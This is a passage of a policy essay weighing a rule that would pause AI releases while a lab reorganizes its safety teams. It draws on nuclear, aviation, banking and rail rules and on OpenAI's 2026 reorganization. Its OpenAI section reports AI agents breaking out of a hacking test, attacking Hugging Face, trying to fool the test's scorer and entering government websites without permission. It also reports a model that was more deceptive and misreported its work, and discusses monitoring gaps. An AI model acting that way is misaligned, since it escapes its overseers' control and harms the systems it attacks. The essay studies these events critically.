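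A pause on new releases does not stop users from looking for ways around the safeguards on models already on the market. During a holiday freeze, GitLab keeps an engineer on call for problems with running systems. A lab would likewise need enough people monitoring its existing models, and it would be a mistake to move them all into planning the reorganization just because no launch is due.

Fixes to safeguards would need an exemption, as they do in software. Allowing a lab to update a filter that blocks dangerous requests should be uncontroversial, but a new model with better safeguards is a harder case. GPT-6 Astra refused far more harmful cybersecurity requests than its predecessor, so delaying it would have left people using a model that was easier to misuse. But Astra was also much better at hacking, so a request that got past its safeguards could have done far more damage. Supporters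 of a stability rule would probably not want to exempt a model like that as an urgent fix, even though its better safeguards were one.

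## Rules in other industries that tie operations to oversight staff

Software companies choose their own freezes and can end them whenever they like. In aviation, medicine, finance, nuclear power and rail, laws and contracts restrict what a company may do when the people who oversee its work leave or change jobs. If one of these fields banned new products or operations during a reorganization, supporters of a stability rule would have a precedent.

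### Posts that someone must fill

Under Part 119 of the US aviation regulations, an airline that flies large passenger aircraft must normally have a director of safety, a director of operations, a director of maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector. If one of them leaves, the airline must tell the FAA within 10 days. It can keep flying in the meantime, though the FAA can use its general powers against an airline it considers badly run. The rule also would not cover a vacancy in a more junior post, such as the lead mechanic's job that Continental Express left unfilled.

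The European Union is stricter about medicines. A manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, an expert with legally defined training and experience. Before a batch goes on sale, this person must certify that the company made and tested it according to the law and the product's license. No manager can override this requirement, but any Qualified Person at the company can certify a batch, so a manufacturer with two can keep releasing batches if one leaves.

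The EU applied the rule literally after Britain left. It stopped accepting certificates from Qualified Persons in Britain, so manufacturers had to move the work to people inside the EU, even though the medicines, and often the factories, were the same as before. Filling the post isn't enough to satisfy the rule, because the Qualified Person has to review the evidence for each batch. That makes it a readiness rule with a named person in charge. A factory can reorganize repeatedly, provided that a qualified person still certifies every batch.

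British banks and insurers need their regulators' approval for the people in their most senior posts, including the chief executive and the head of risk. When one of these people falls ill or resigns without warning, the firm may use a stand-in who has not been approved. The traditional limit was 12 weeks in any 12 months, which often ran out before the regulators had approved a permanent successor. In July 2025 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, proposed giving firms 12 weeks to apply for approval and letting the stand-in stay until the regulators decided.

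In both versions, the deadline applies to the stand-in, not the business. When NatWest's chief executive resigned overnight in July 2023, the bank named a successor the same day, subject to the regulators' approval, and its branches opened as usual. Closing a bank because its chief executive had left would do far more harm than running it for a few weeks under a temporary one.

Investors in private funds commit money for about ten years, largely because they trust a few named managers. Many fund contracts therefore include a key-person clause, which suspends new investments if a certain number of those managers leave or stop working full time on the fund. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents investors, recommends that the suspension be automatic and become permanent unless investors vote within 180 days to end it. In 2017, one of the two founders of the venture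 capital firm Binary Capital resigned, which triggered the firm's key-person clause.

The key-person clause is the rule here that works most like a pause on AI releases. While the suspension lasts, the fund keeps managing the companies it already owns and can usually complete deals it has signed, but it can't start new ones. The investors, who bear the risk, decide when to lift the suspension, rather than the managers who want to resume investing. But only the loss of particular people triggers the clause, so a fund could reorganize completely without a suspension as long as the named managers stayed. The clause would, however, cover resignations that a stability rule does not.

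### Enough people in the control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift at a nuclear power plant. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two other operators on site. One of the senior operators must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed operator must be at the controls. If someone falls ill, the plant's operating rules typically allow two hours to find a replacement.

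A minimum staffing rule is easy to check and measures capacity directly. A mass resignation would violate it on the first understaffed shift. But it doesn't test what staff know or whether they are doing their jobs. On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room, even though the plant had the right number of them.

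The NRC let the first of the two reactors restart in 1989, after the owner had replaced managers and retrained its operators. This is almost the reverse of a stability rule, because the regulator stopped operations over a bad existing organization and allowed them again only after the company had reorganized.

### Grading a reorganization by its risks

Britain has the most developed rule on reorganizations. Its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches the same conditions to every nuclear site license. Condition 36 requires the license holder to keep enough money and staff to operate safely and to control any change to its organization or resources that may affect safety. The license holder must grade such changes by their importance to safety and justify them in writing. ONR can order the license holder to halt a change, which may then resume only with ONR's consent.

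In practice, most companies use four grades, according to ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors.

| Grade | Examples | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merger or sale of the company; large-scale outsourcing of important safety work | Get ONR's agreement first |
| 2 | Changes to a whole department or several layers of management; a large cut to a safety team | Give ONR at least 20 working days' notice, and wait if ONR decides to review the change |
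| 3 | A small cut to a team; moving responsibilities between departments | Assess the risks and record the change in a register that ONR can inspect |
| 4 | Staff leaving at the end of a project | Record the change in the same register |

The requirement to wait for agreement comes from arrangements each company makes with ONR, not from the wording of condition 36. ONR expects to rarely use its legal power to halt a change, but that power gives companies good reason to discuss large reorganizations with ONR early.

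The company has to grade a change by the harm it could do if it went badly, before counting any planned precautions. Otherwise a manager could give a drastic cut a low grade by promising to handle it well. ONR also warns against "salami slicing," in which a company splits a large reorganization into small changes that each look harmless. Inspectors check the register for groups of related changes. A stability rule would need a similar check, since a lab could move a safety team's staff a few at a time and never announce a reorganization.

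For a serious change, the company then identifies what it needs before going ahead, such as a trained successor or a period in which the old and new staff work side by side. It also chooses warning signs to monitor, such as overtime, unfinished training and maintenance backlogs. ONR prefers these to accident rates, which would reveal a problem only after it had done harm. If the possible consequences are severe, the company may need to keep the change reversible for a while. When the change is complete, the company checks whether it worked as intended.

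Replacing one person with an equally qualified successor does not normally trigger this process, but replacing several people in the same area does. A similar rule for AI labs would exempt a trained deputy taking over a safety team, which is when a pause achieves least. The guide also lists changes that can do lasting damage even if they go smoothly. One is removing the head of safety from the company's board or executive team, which can deprive its leaders of independent advice. ONR's inspectors can question whether the company should make such a change at all.

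The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a similar standard for nuclear plants worldwide. As quoted by ONR, it requires the operator to analyze any proposed organizational change that might be important to safety before making the change. But the operator does the analysis itself, and the IAEA cannot order a plant in a member country to stop a reorganization. The standard takes effect mainly through national regulators such as ONR, which uses it as a benchmark for its own rules.

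### The British Energy staff cuts

ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, faced a hard case just as condition 36 came into force. British Energy had taken over eight nuclear power stations when the government privatized them in 1996, and its two operating companies then began cutting staff. In 1997 and 1998 inspectors reviewed the companies' procedures for managing these cuts and found them generally acceptable. British Energy then proposed to combine the two companies' technical teams on January 1, 1999. The inspectorate let the companies merge their boards and some functions unrelated to safety, but withheld its agreement to the rest until it completed an audit.

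The audit report, which the American antinuclear group NIRS (2000) later submitted in a US licensing case, shows how far practice had drifted from the procedures. The inspectors and their colleagues interviewed more than 250 people and found that the larger company had never worked out the minimum set of skills it needed to keep. In several fields it depended on a single expert. It had cut staff because it expected less work, but the work had not shrunk, so it relied on contractors, including some people it had just let go.

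The companies had also weakened their own safeguards. A requirement to train a replacement before someone left could become a promise to "provide training," with no deadline. Managers sometimes signed the paperwork justifying a departure after the person had gone. This is strong evidence for premise 3, because the inspectors had already reviewed the procedures and found nothing seriously wrong with them. They discovered the problem only when they interviewed the staff and looked at what had happened to the work.

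The inspectorate told British Energy to stop cutting staff until the company could show that its forecasts of future work were reliable and its changes would not make the plants less safe. It did not tell the company to shut down any reactors. The inspectors considered the problems significant in the medium to long term but not an immediate danger.

The hold lasted well beyond a few months. Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* describes a later progress review, in which the inspectorate had fully closed only 6 of its 103 recommendations and did not expect to finish until well into 2002, about three years after the audit. The inspectorate still refused to approve further cuts to safety-related staff. The companies had new procedures, but the inspectorate wanted proof that they worked, and the companies could prove this only by making some changes. One option under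 discussion was to let most changes go ahead and hold back only those that cut safety-related jobs.

A lab would have the same difficulty showing that its reorganized safety team was ready, since the team can't show that it reviews models well without reviewing one. British Energy's example suggests starting the team on lower-risk work while the lab postpones the riskiest decisions.

Condition 36 deserves only part of the credit for this outcome. It took effect in August 1999, after the inspectors had visited British Energy and months after they first blocked the merger of the technical teams. The inspectorate already had considerable influence because it controlled the company's licenses. According to Nuclear Engineering International, chief inspector Laurence Williams told a parliamentary committee that the condition would help the inspectorate control changes in an industry under pressure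 to cut staff and outsource work. This case doesn't show whether the hold prevented any accidents.

More recently, ONR has reviewed organizations before they took over whole sites, under a separate licensing process that follows the same principle. Before Magnox became responsible for the Dounreay site in Scotland in April 2023, ONR (2023) assessed whether Magnox had the staff and organization to do the job. In 2026 ONR approved the transfer of the closed Hunterston B power station from EDF to a government-owned company. The 246 people who worked there were to move with the site, along with thousands of files, according to World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B site relicensed for decommissioning*, so the new licensee would keep most of the people who knew the plant.

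### Safety plans for railroad mergers

The United States has applied a similar idea to railroads since 2002, partly because of the accidents that followed Union Pacific's merger with Southern Pacific. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002) requires two of the largest railroads to file a detailed safety plan with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) if they want to merge. The rule also covers a large railroad that takes over a medium-sized one and combines their operations.

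The plan must describe how the railroads' operating rules, training and computer systems differ and how the railroads will reconcile them. It must give current and proposed staff numbers for each kind of job the merger affects, including the managers who oversee safety programs. It must also explain how the railroads determine dispatchers' workload, a concern after the Devine collision. For each subject, it must set out the steps, budget and timetable.

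The FRA approves a plan if it gives "reasonable assurance of safety at every step of the transaction". A separate agency, the Surface Transportation Board, decides whether the merger may go ahead. Until it decides, the two railroads keep running trains as separate companies. If they merge, the new railroad must follow the approved plan until the integration is complete, and the FRA can penalize it for failing to do so. The FRA reports to the board on progress for up to five years.

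Union Pacific is now going through this process because it wants to buy Norfolk Southern. The board rejected the company's first application in January 2026 because it lacked details such as market share, according to Bloomberg Government's *Union Pacific Signals Resubmitted Merger Bid Coming By April 30* (2026). Bloomberg Government expected a final decision in 2027. The railroads filed a new application in April. The Surface Transportation Board (2026) accepted it in May but put the case on hold while it waited for more information. The review resumed in August, and in September Union Pacific (2026) announced that the board had unanimously refused to dismiss the case.

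Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's *Safety Integration Plan* (2026) proposes combining the two railroads' operations over three years. Each railroad would keep its own approved safety programs until the two had reviewed both sets and were ready to merge them. This avoids a period in which the old program has ended and nobody yet understands the new one. A lab that combined two testing teams could likewise keep both sets of tests until the combined team had shown it could replace them.

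The railroads also write that they expect the merger to cause no harm to safety. They have an interest in saying so, and the FRA's review exists partly to check such claims. Even a reviewed plan can miss problems. Canadian Pacific filed a safety plan before it took over Kansas City Southern in 2023. Two years later, the combined railroad switched part of its US network to a new computer system, and trains in the South ran late for weeks. The switch led to delays rather than accidents, but it was the kind of systems integration that the plan has to cover.

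### Whether any rule requires stability

The table sorts the eight rules by what they test.

| Rule | What it tests | Trigger | What stops | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline posts | A post is filled | A required manager leaves | Nothing automatically | The airline, by filling the post |
| EU Qualified Person | A post is filled, and its holder has checked the batch | Every new batch | Sale of the batch | Any Qualified Person at the company |
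| UK temporary cover | A post is filled | A senior manager is suddenly absent | The stand-in's work, if time runs out | Regulators, by approving someone |
| Key-person clause | Named people are still there | Enough of them leave | New investments | The fund's investors |
| US control rooms | Enough staff are present | Every shift | Normal operation, if the shortage lasts | The plant, or the NRC after a shutdown order |
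| UK condition 36 | The company assessed the change beforehand | A proposed change | The change | The company, or ONR for serious changes |
| IAEA standard | The company assessed the change beforehand | A proposed change | The change | The operator |
| US railroad plans | The company assessed the change beforehand | A proposed merger | The merger | Surface Transportation Board |

Half of these rules depend on whether a post is filled or a named person is still there. That is probably the most common approach elsewhere too, because a regulator can check a name on a form in minutes. Such rules are also the easiest to satisfy without achieving much. ONR's *LC 36*, another guide for inspectors, states that "the mere occupation of posts is not sufficient" and that inspectors should check whether people can do their jobs. Rules that require a company to assess a change beforehand are rarer and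 need a regulator with enough expertise to judge the assessment.

None of the eight rules requires an organization to be stable. Airlines, drug factories, banks, nuclear plants and railroads may all operate while they reorganize. Some industry or contract may have such a rule, but its absence in nuclear power is significant because nuclear regulators have thought hard about reorganizations and can shut plants down.

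The lack of a precedent doesn't prove that a stability rule is a bad idea, because most of these industries provide services that people need every day, and stopping them would cause immediate harm. Nobody depends on an unreleased model. Investment funds, the only ones of these industries that accept an automatic halt, are closer to AI labs because delaying a new investment rarely hurts anyone but the investors. But even their halt depends on who has left, and it can end as soon as investors are satisfied with the people who remain.

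### Holding back the reorganization or the product

Condition 36 and a stability rule both keep a company from doing two risky things at once, but they delay different ones. Suppose a lab wants to merge two testing teams in June and release a model in July. Under a stability rule, the lab could merge the teams on schedule but would have to delay the release. Under a rule like condition 36, it couldn't merge them until it had shown it could do so safely, and the old teams would review the model in July.

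Reviewing the reorganization before it happens has a large advantage because the people who know the most are still in their jobs. Managers may be able to learn from them what knowledge would be lost, even if they couldn't tell afterward. ONR advises companies to consult the staff affected by a change, since many of them know things about their work that nobody else does. In the earlier example of the biology team, a duty to list open questions before the breakup would have given the departing head a reason to mention the unreliable test score.

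A review before a reorganization is meant to keep the risk of a mistake from rising, whereas a stability rule imposes a delay until that risk has fallen again. If the reviewers decide that the new arrangement would be permanently worse, for instance because the head of safety could no longer object to a launch, they can ask for a different one.

But a regulator can only hold back changes that a company chooses to make. The inspectorate could stop British Energy from cutting jobs, but it couldn't stop the company's experts from resigning to work elsewhere, and some did. Many reorganizations at AI labs likewise begin when a leader leaves and has to be replaced. ONR suggests that companies use the same assessment for long-standing vacancies, but by then the knowledge may already be lost. In such cases, only the product can still be delayed.

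Delaying a reorganization can also leave a weak safety team in charge of releases for longer. A sensible reviewer would quickly approve replacing the team with a stronger one, but staff who could lose their jobs would have an incentive to argue that the change was dangerous.

Nuclear regulators have another reason to hold back the reorganization. After a running reactor shuts down, its fuel is still hot and radioactive, and skilled people have to keep cooling it, so the plant needs a competent organization even when it is stopped. This reason doesn't apply to an unreleased model, which is more like a reactor that has not yet started up, though a lab may already be using the model internally.

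ONR does make companies wait before they can build and run a new nuclear plant. It expects a new operator's system for managing organizational change to have been working for about 12 months before it decides on the site license. The organization can still change during that year. New operators grow quickly, and ONR accepts that they may not get everything right the first time. The year lets them show that they can keep control of safety while they change.

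## AI models released during safety reorganizations

AI labs have no equivalent of Britain's rule on nuclear reorganizations, so a lab can release models while it rearranges its safety teams. Within two months in the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed who its safety teams report to, lost several of those teams' leaders and released the most capable model it had ever offered to the public. Because much of this happened publicly, it is the best available test of the argument for pausing.

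### OpenAI in 2026

| Date | Safety organization | Models |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team and hires a new head of Preparedness | OpenAI deploys the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| July 9 | | GPT-5.6 comes out |
| July 10 | Wired reports that the safety teams now answer to a vice president of research and safety | |
| July 21 | | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
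| End of July | The head of safety leaves; OpenAI disbands the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times, which OpenAI denies | |
| August 7 | | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI refers to the interim head of safety as its head of safety | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| September 3 | | GPT-6 Astra comes out |
| Late September | | GPT-6 Sol and Luna come out; OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models |
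| September 28 | | OpenAI drops the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 to 3 | News breaks that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers; David Robinson explains his resignation | |

Wired's Maxwell Zeff broke the news of OpenAI's reorganization a day after GPT-5.6 came out. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would fill in for him.

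The old organization must have done nearly all of the review of GPT-5.6. A stability rule that took effect when news of the reorganization came out would not have covered the model, which was released a day earlier, even though OpenAI had found that it misbehaved in more worrying ways than earlier models.

Astra's review took place under different leaders. Heidecke's job had included the tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group, also left in July, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports. Dylan Scandinaro, the head of Preparedness, moved within the company to work on AI that improves itself, after about five months in the post. Three of the people who had led the release gate left their jobs in the weeks before OpenAI had to judge its first Critical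 model.

The departures of chief futurist Joshua Achiam and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar probably mattered less, because neither job has a formal part in OpenAI's release process.

### Why OpenAI merged safety with research

Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which in Chen's words created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. This is sensible because a flaw that comes from training is easier to fix during training than a week before launch.

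OpenAI credits Astra's better behavior to several long-running projects, which must have begun before July, so the improvement does not show that the merger worked.

Critics of the merger think a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. According to TNW, a named team, Preparedness, used to make the decisions about catastrophic risks, so regulators, reporters and colleagues could hold it responsible. Senior people inside the teams that build the product now make those decisions.

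OpenAI replied that the leaders for each major risk all report to Jain. This means someone is responsible for each risk and Jain can see all of them. But it doesn't address the complaint about independence, because Jain reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen.

If the critics are right, OpenAI's safety leaders should have found it harder to stop a launch after July. The company's next few decisions are a partial test of this.

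### The Hugging Face break-in

The worst failure of the summer happened inside OpenAI, when some of its models escaped onto the internet during a test of how well they could hack. About 700 agents, which are copies of a model working on their own, took part in attacks on Hugging Face. According to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), they were trying to fool the program that scored the test.

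Three outside investigators, working with the research nonprofit METR, spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts alone were about as long as 10,000 novels, so the investigators used AI to read them. Its analysis sometimes favored the agents under investigation, so even the best outside account of the break-in may have missed things.

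The trouble seems to have started before the reorganization, although both came to light in July. TNW reports that the breakout went undetected for months. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the site by June. If so, the agents were already out of control while Heidecke was head of safety and the Preparedness team was intact, so the structure that critics wanted to keep did not prevent the break-in.

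According to OpenAI, its routine monitoring before the break-in covered internal use of frontier models and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but not every test in which a model could use tools. The company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the attack, but it had not applied them to its own tests. METR later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as of July 21, but there is no earlier measurement to show whether the reorganization had made the monitoring worse.

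Other labs had similar trouble. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company set up the test incorrectly. Axios reports that every major lab had disclosed cyber incidents by then. The simplest explanation is that models across the industry had become too good at hacking for the test environments.

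A pause on releases would not have stopped these tests. Failures may also lead to reorganizations, because a lab that has just had a serious failure has good reason to reorganize the people responsible. OpenAI says it was streamlining, and no public information links the reported breakup of the Preparedness team to the break-in. But if labs often reorganize after failures, incidents would cluster around reorganizations even if reorganizations did no harm.

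### The slowdown in August

About a week after the Preparedness team reportedly ended, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its most important model. The first worrying results came in over a few days in early August. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

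On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training for two weeks. This was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its September 1 post, it connected the two more closely, saying that the pause followed the break-in and gave engineers time to strengthen the systems used for training.

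The new rules gave some safety staff more authority. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

Under Premise 2, authority and capacity should fall during a reorganization. They seem to have risen in these respects, though OpenAI is the only source for how the rules work in practice.

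All this counts against the view that OpenAI's release gate had stopped working, since a failed gate would have let Astra through on its original schedule. But a weakened safety organization could also have made the August decision, because it was easy to get right. Astra had a perfect score on a standard hacking test, the Preparedness Framework specified what the company should do at the Critical level, and OpenAI's models had just made headlines by breaking into another company.

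There may also have been much less turnover among the people who tested Astra than among their leaders. TNW found no sign that anyone lost a job when OpenAI divided up the Preparedness work. If the same specialists ran the same tests in August as in June, the case is weak evidence of what happens when a lab loses its testers. TNW also notes that OpenAI has not disclosed who made the August decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new leaders pushed for it or went along with it.

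### The GPT-6.1 Astra launch

OpenAI again chose caution with GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on September 28 that it would not launch the model in October as planned. News outlets described the decision differently. Reuters, in a story that Geo News ran as *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), wrote that OpenAI had abandoned the launch. CBS News wrote in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) that the company had chosen not to release the model, and Beaumont (2026) called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. All three reported that the model would not launch in October and that safety was the reason.

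Jain explained that the new model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and accurately telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

This is better evidence than the August slowdown. No written threshold required OpenAI to act, so someone had to decide that a model with real improvements was still not good enough. The person who publicly defended that decision had taken over the safety teams less than three months earlier and reported to the research side of the company. The critics' argument implies that a safety leader in that position would struggle to stop a launch.

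The timing makes it harder to credit the safety teams alone. Earlier that month, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace of development, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so a risky launch would have been embarrassing. But the decision also had a drawback, because OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, began the same day as that meeting.

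OpenAI was releasing other models throughout this period. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna a week earlier. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission. The disclosures don't establish whether this happened before or after the August safeguards, so they are weak evidence about whether those safeguards worked.

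### How much two cautious decisions prove

A rough calculation helps to show how far these decisions should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thought in July that there was an even chance that the reorganization had weakened OpenAI's gate. Suppose also that a healthy gate would catch a danger as obvious as Astra's hacking ability 99% of the time, and a weakened one 90% of the time. When OpenAI catches it, the odds that the gate is weak change from 1 to

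1 × (0.90 / 0.99) ≈ 0.91,

which is a probability of about 48%. The observer has learned almost nothing.

GPT-6.1 Astra's flaws were less obvious. If a healthy gate would stop such a model 80% of the time and a weakened one 50% of the time, the odds fall from 0.91 to 0.91 × (0.50 / 0.80) ≈ 0.57. This lowers the probability from about 48% to about 36%, which still leaves plenty of room for doubt.

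The percentages are invented, and someone who thinks public pressure made both decisions inevitable should put them closer together. The calculation also leaves out any danger that OpenAI failed to notice. GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna all passed through the gate after the reorganization, and a missed danger in one of them might not be discovered for months.

### What a stability rule would have done

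The effect of a stability rule on these releases would have depended almost entirely on when the reorganization ended.

| When the pause ends | Date | Releases held back |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI stops calling Jain interim | By August 18 | None |
| 90 days after the July 10 report | October 8 | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |
| 90 days after the reported end of the Preparedness team | About October 29 | The same three, and probably GPT-6.1 Astra |

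Under the first version, the rule would have changed nothing, because Astra was not ready in mid-August. OpenAI was still working on its safeguards.

The October 8 version would have held back three models OpenAI judged safe enough. It might then have allowed the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the one model OpenAI judged not safe enough. The gate stopped that launch because of what testers learned about the model, which a date-based rule cannot take into account.

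Supporters of a stability rule could reply that OpenAI might have judged the first three models wrongly. A longer review of Astra would have had some value, since the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But OpenAI knew about this weakness and accepted it when it released the model. Giving a new team more time to settle in would help much more with dangers that people have overlooked than with ones they have already seen and accepted.

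### Robinson and the October dismissals

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, gave a different diagnosis in The Atlantic on October 3. He argued that OpenAI has grown by trial and error, releasing products and fixing the problems that turn up. He wrote that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. One of his examples was the Hugging Face break-in.

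Robinson wants AI labs to learn from nuclear power plants, where careful planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also promised to keep its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage.

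Chen and Robinson both think that fast releases make safety work harder. Chen's solution was to move the safety staff closer to the researchers, while Robinson's is to slow down releases.

Robinson also mentions being among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. This is partly because the company has hired so many people, so it does not prove that experienced staff keep leaving. Still, it means few people at OpenAI can remember how the company reviewed its early models, so each departure from the safety teams could do more harm than it would at an older company.

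The three dismissals reduced the safety staff further. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which they allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements.

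Whoever is right, the dismissals could affect the release gate by making some of the remaining staff more reluctant to discuss their worries with outside experts, even when they have legitimate reasons to do so. Like Robinson's exit, the dismissals would not trigger a stability rule.

### Earlier reorganizations at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Within days, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The team had studied how to control future AI systems much more capable than people, so closing it probably affected long-term research more than the next release.

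The Superalignment team had been short of resources well before it ended. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but Leike wrote that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. A pause after the breakup would have come too late to fix that shortage. Leike has made a similar criticism of the 2026 changes, telling the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favor of attractive products.

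In July 2024 OpenAI moved its head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a new job in research on reasoning. It released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, that September. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October, and OpenAI divided his team among others, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. The AGI Readiness team advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, and it did not run the release tests.

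The 2025 change looks more worrying. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report around the time that Preparedness lost another head. The Financial Times also reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a separate report, and a spokesperson told Obsolete that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

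A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided up that they "could never really tell what we had promised", or whether anyone had done it. If that is accurate, people at OpenAI already lacked an overall view of safety before the company broke up its central team in 2026, though the breakup could have made the problem worse.

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made the team's leader, Achiam, chief futurist. In the same month it hired Scandinaro as head of Preparedness and deployed its first model with High cybersecurity capability. This case is closer to what worries supporters of a pause, because the new head arrived just as the company passed a capability threshold. No public evidence suggests that the model's review suffered as a result, but outsiders know little about how it went.

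Suppose a stability rule had required OpenAI to pause new model releases for 90 days after each of these changes, from the end of Superalignment in May 2024 to the reported end of the Preparedness team in July 2026. The company could not have released a new model for about 18 of the 29 months between May 2024 and late October 2026. A rule that exempted teams with no role in the release gate would have blocked releases for less time, but someone would have had to decide which teams those were.

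### Other labs

Other labs have also released models soon after changing the people responsible for safety. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, with Jared Kaplan, and it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet a week later. Both men had worked at the company since co-founding it, so the change was similar to a trained deputy taking over, in which case a pause achieves little.

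Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. It released Llama 3 the following April, with the team still disbanded. A 90-day pause would have ended about two months before that launch, so it would not have delayed the model.

Some reorganizations are mergers of whole companies or research groups. Google combined its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind in April 2023 and announced a new model, PaLM 2, about three weeks later. SpaceX's merger with xAI in 2026 changed who owned the lab, but that alone does not show whether the people who test its models kept their jobs, managers or influence. A stability rule would have to be based on what happens to the safety staff rather than on the merger itself.

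These cases are too few and too different from one another to show whether reorganizations make releases more dangerous. There is no agreed measure of a bad release, and labs usually don't publish the dates on which testers join, leave or change managers. Repeating the hospital studies for AI labs would require both.

### Calls for a pause

Nobody appears to have publicly asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-6 Astra because it was reorganizing its safety teams, so OpenAI never had to answer the argument for pausing directly. It defended the new structure and denied having disbanded the Preparedness team, but neither statement addressed whether a release should wait.

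The many calls for a slowdown that summer were reactions to the break-ins rather than to a safety reorganization. More than 1,000 tech workers signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, according to B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack*. Senator Bernie Sanders urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop building machines that people cannot control. They wanted to slow development itself, which goes well beyond a pause on releases at one lab.

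Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehavior that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary. This argument follows the logic of a readiness rule, but it depends on trusting the lab's own account of its protections.

Blumenthal came closest to questioning the release process. In the letter of September 9, six days after Astra came out, the senator asked why OpenAI had deployed a model that was better at evading monitoring so soon after the break-in. Blumenthal did not mention the reorganization, but two of the other questions bear on it. The senator asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would be better evidence than another organization chart of whether safety staff can still stop a launch.

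## The costs of pausing and the incentives it creates

Premise 5 claims that the harm a pause avoids outweighs the costs of delay and the incentives the rule creates. Leaving the incentives aside for now, a pause is worthwhile if

*r* × *d* × *L* > *c* × *T*.

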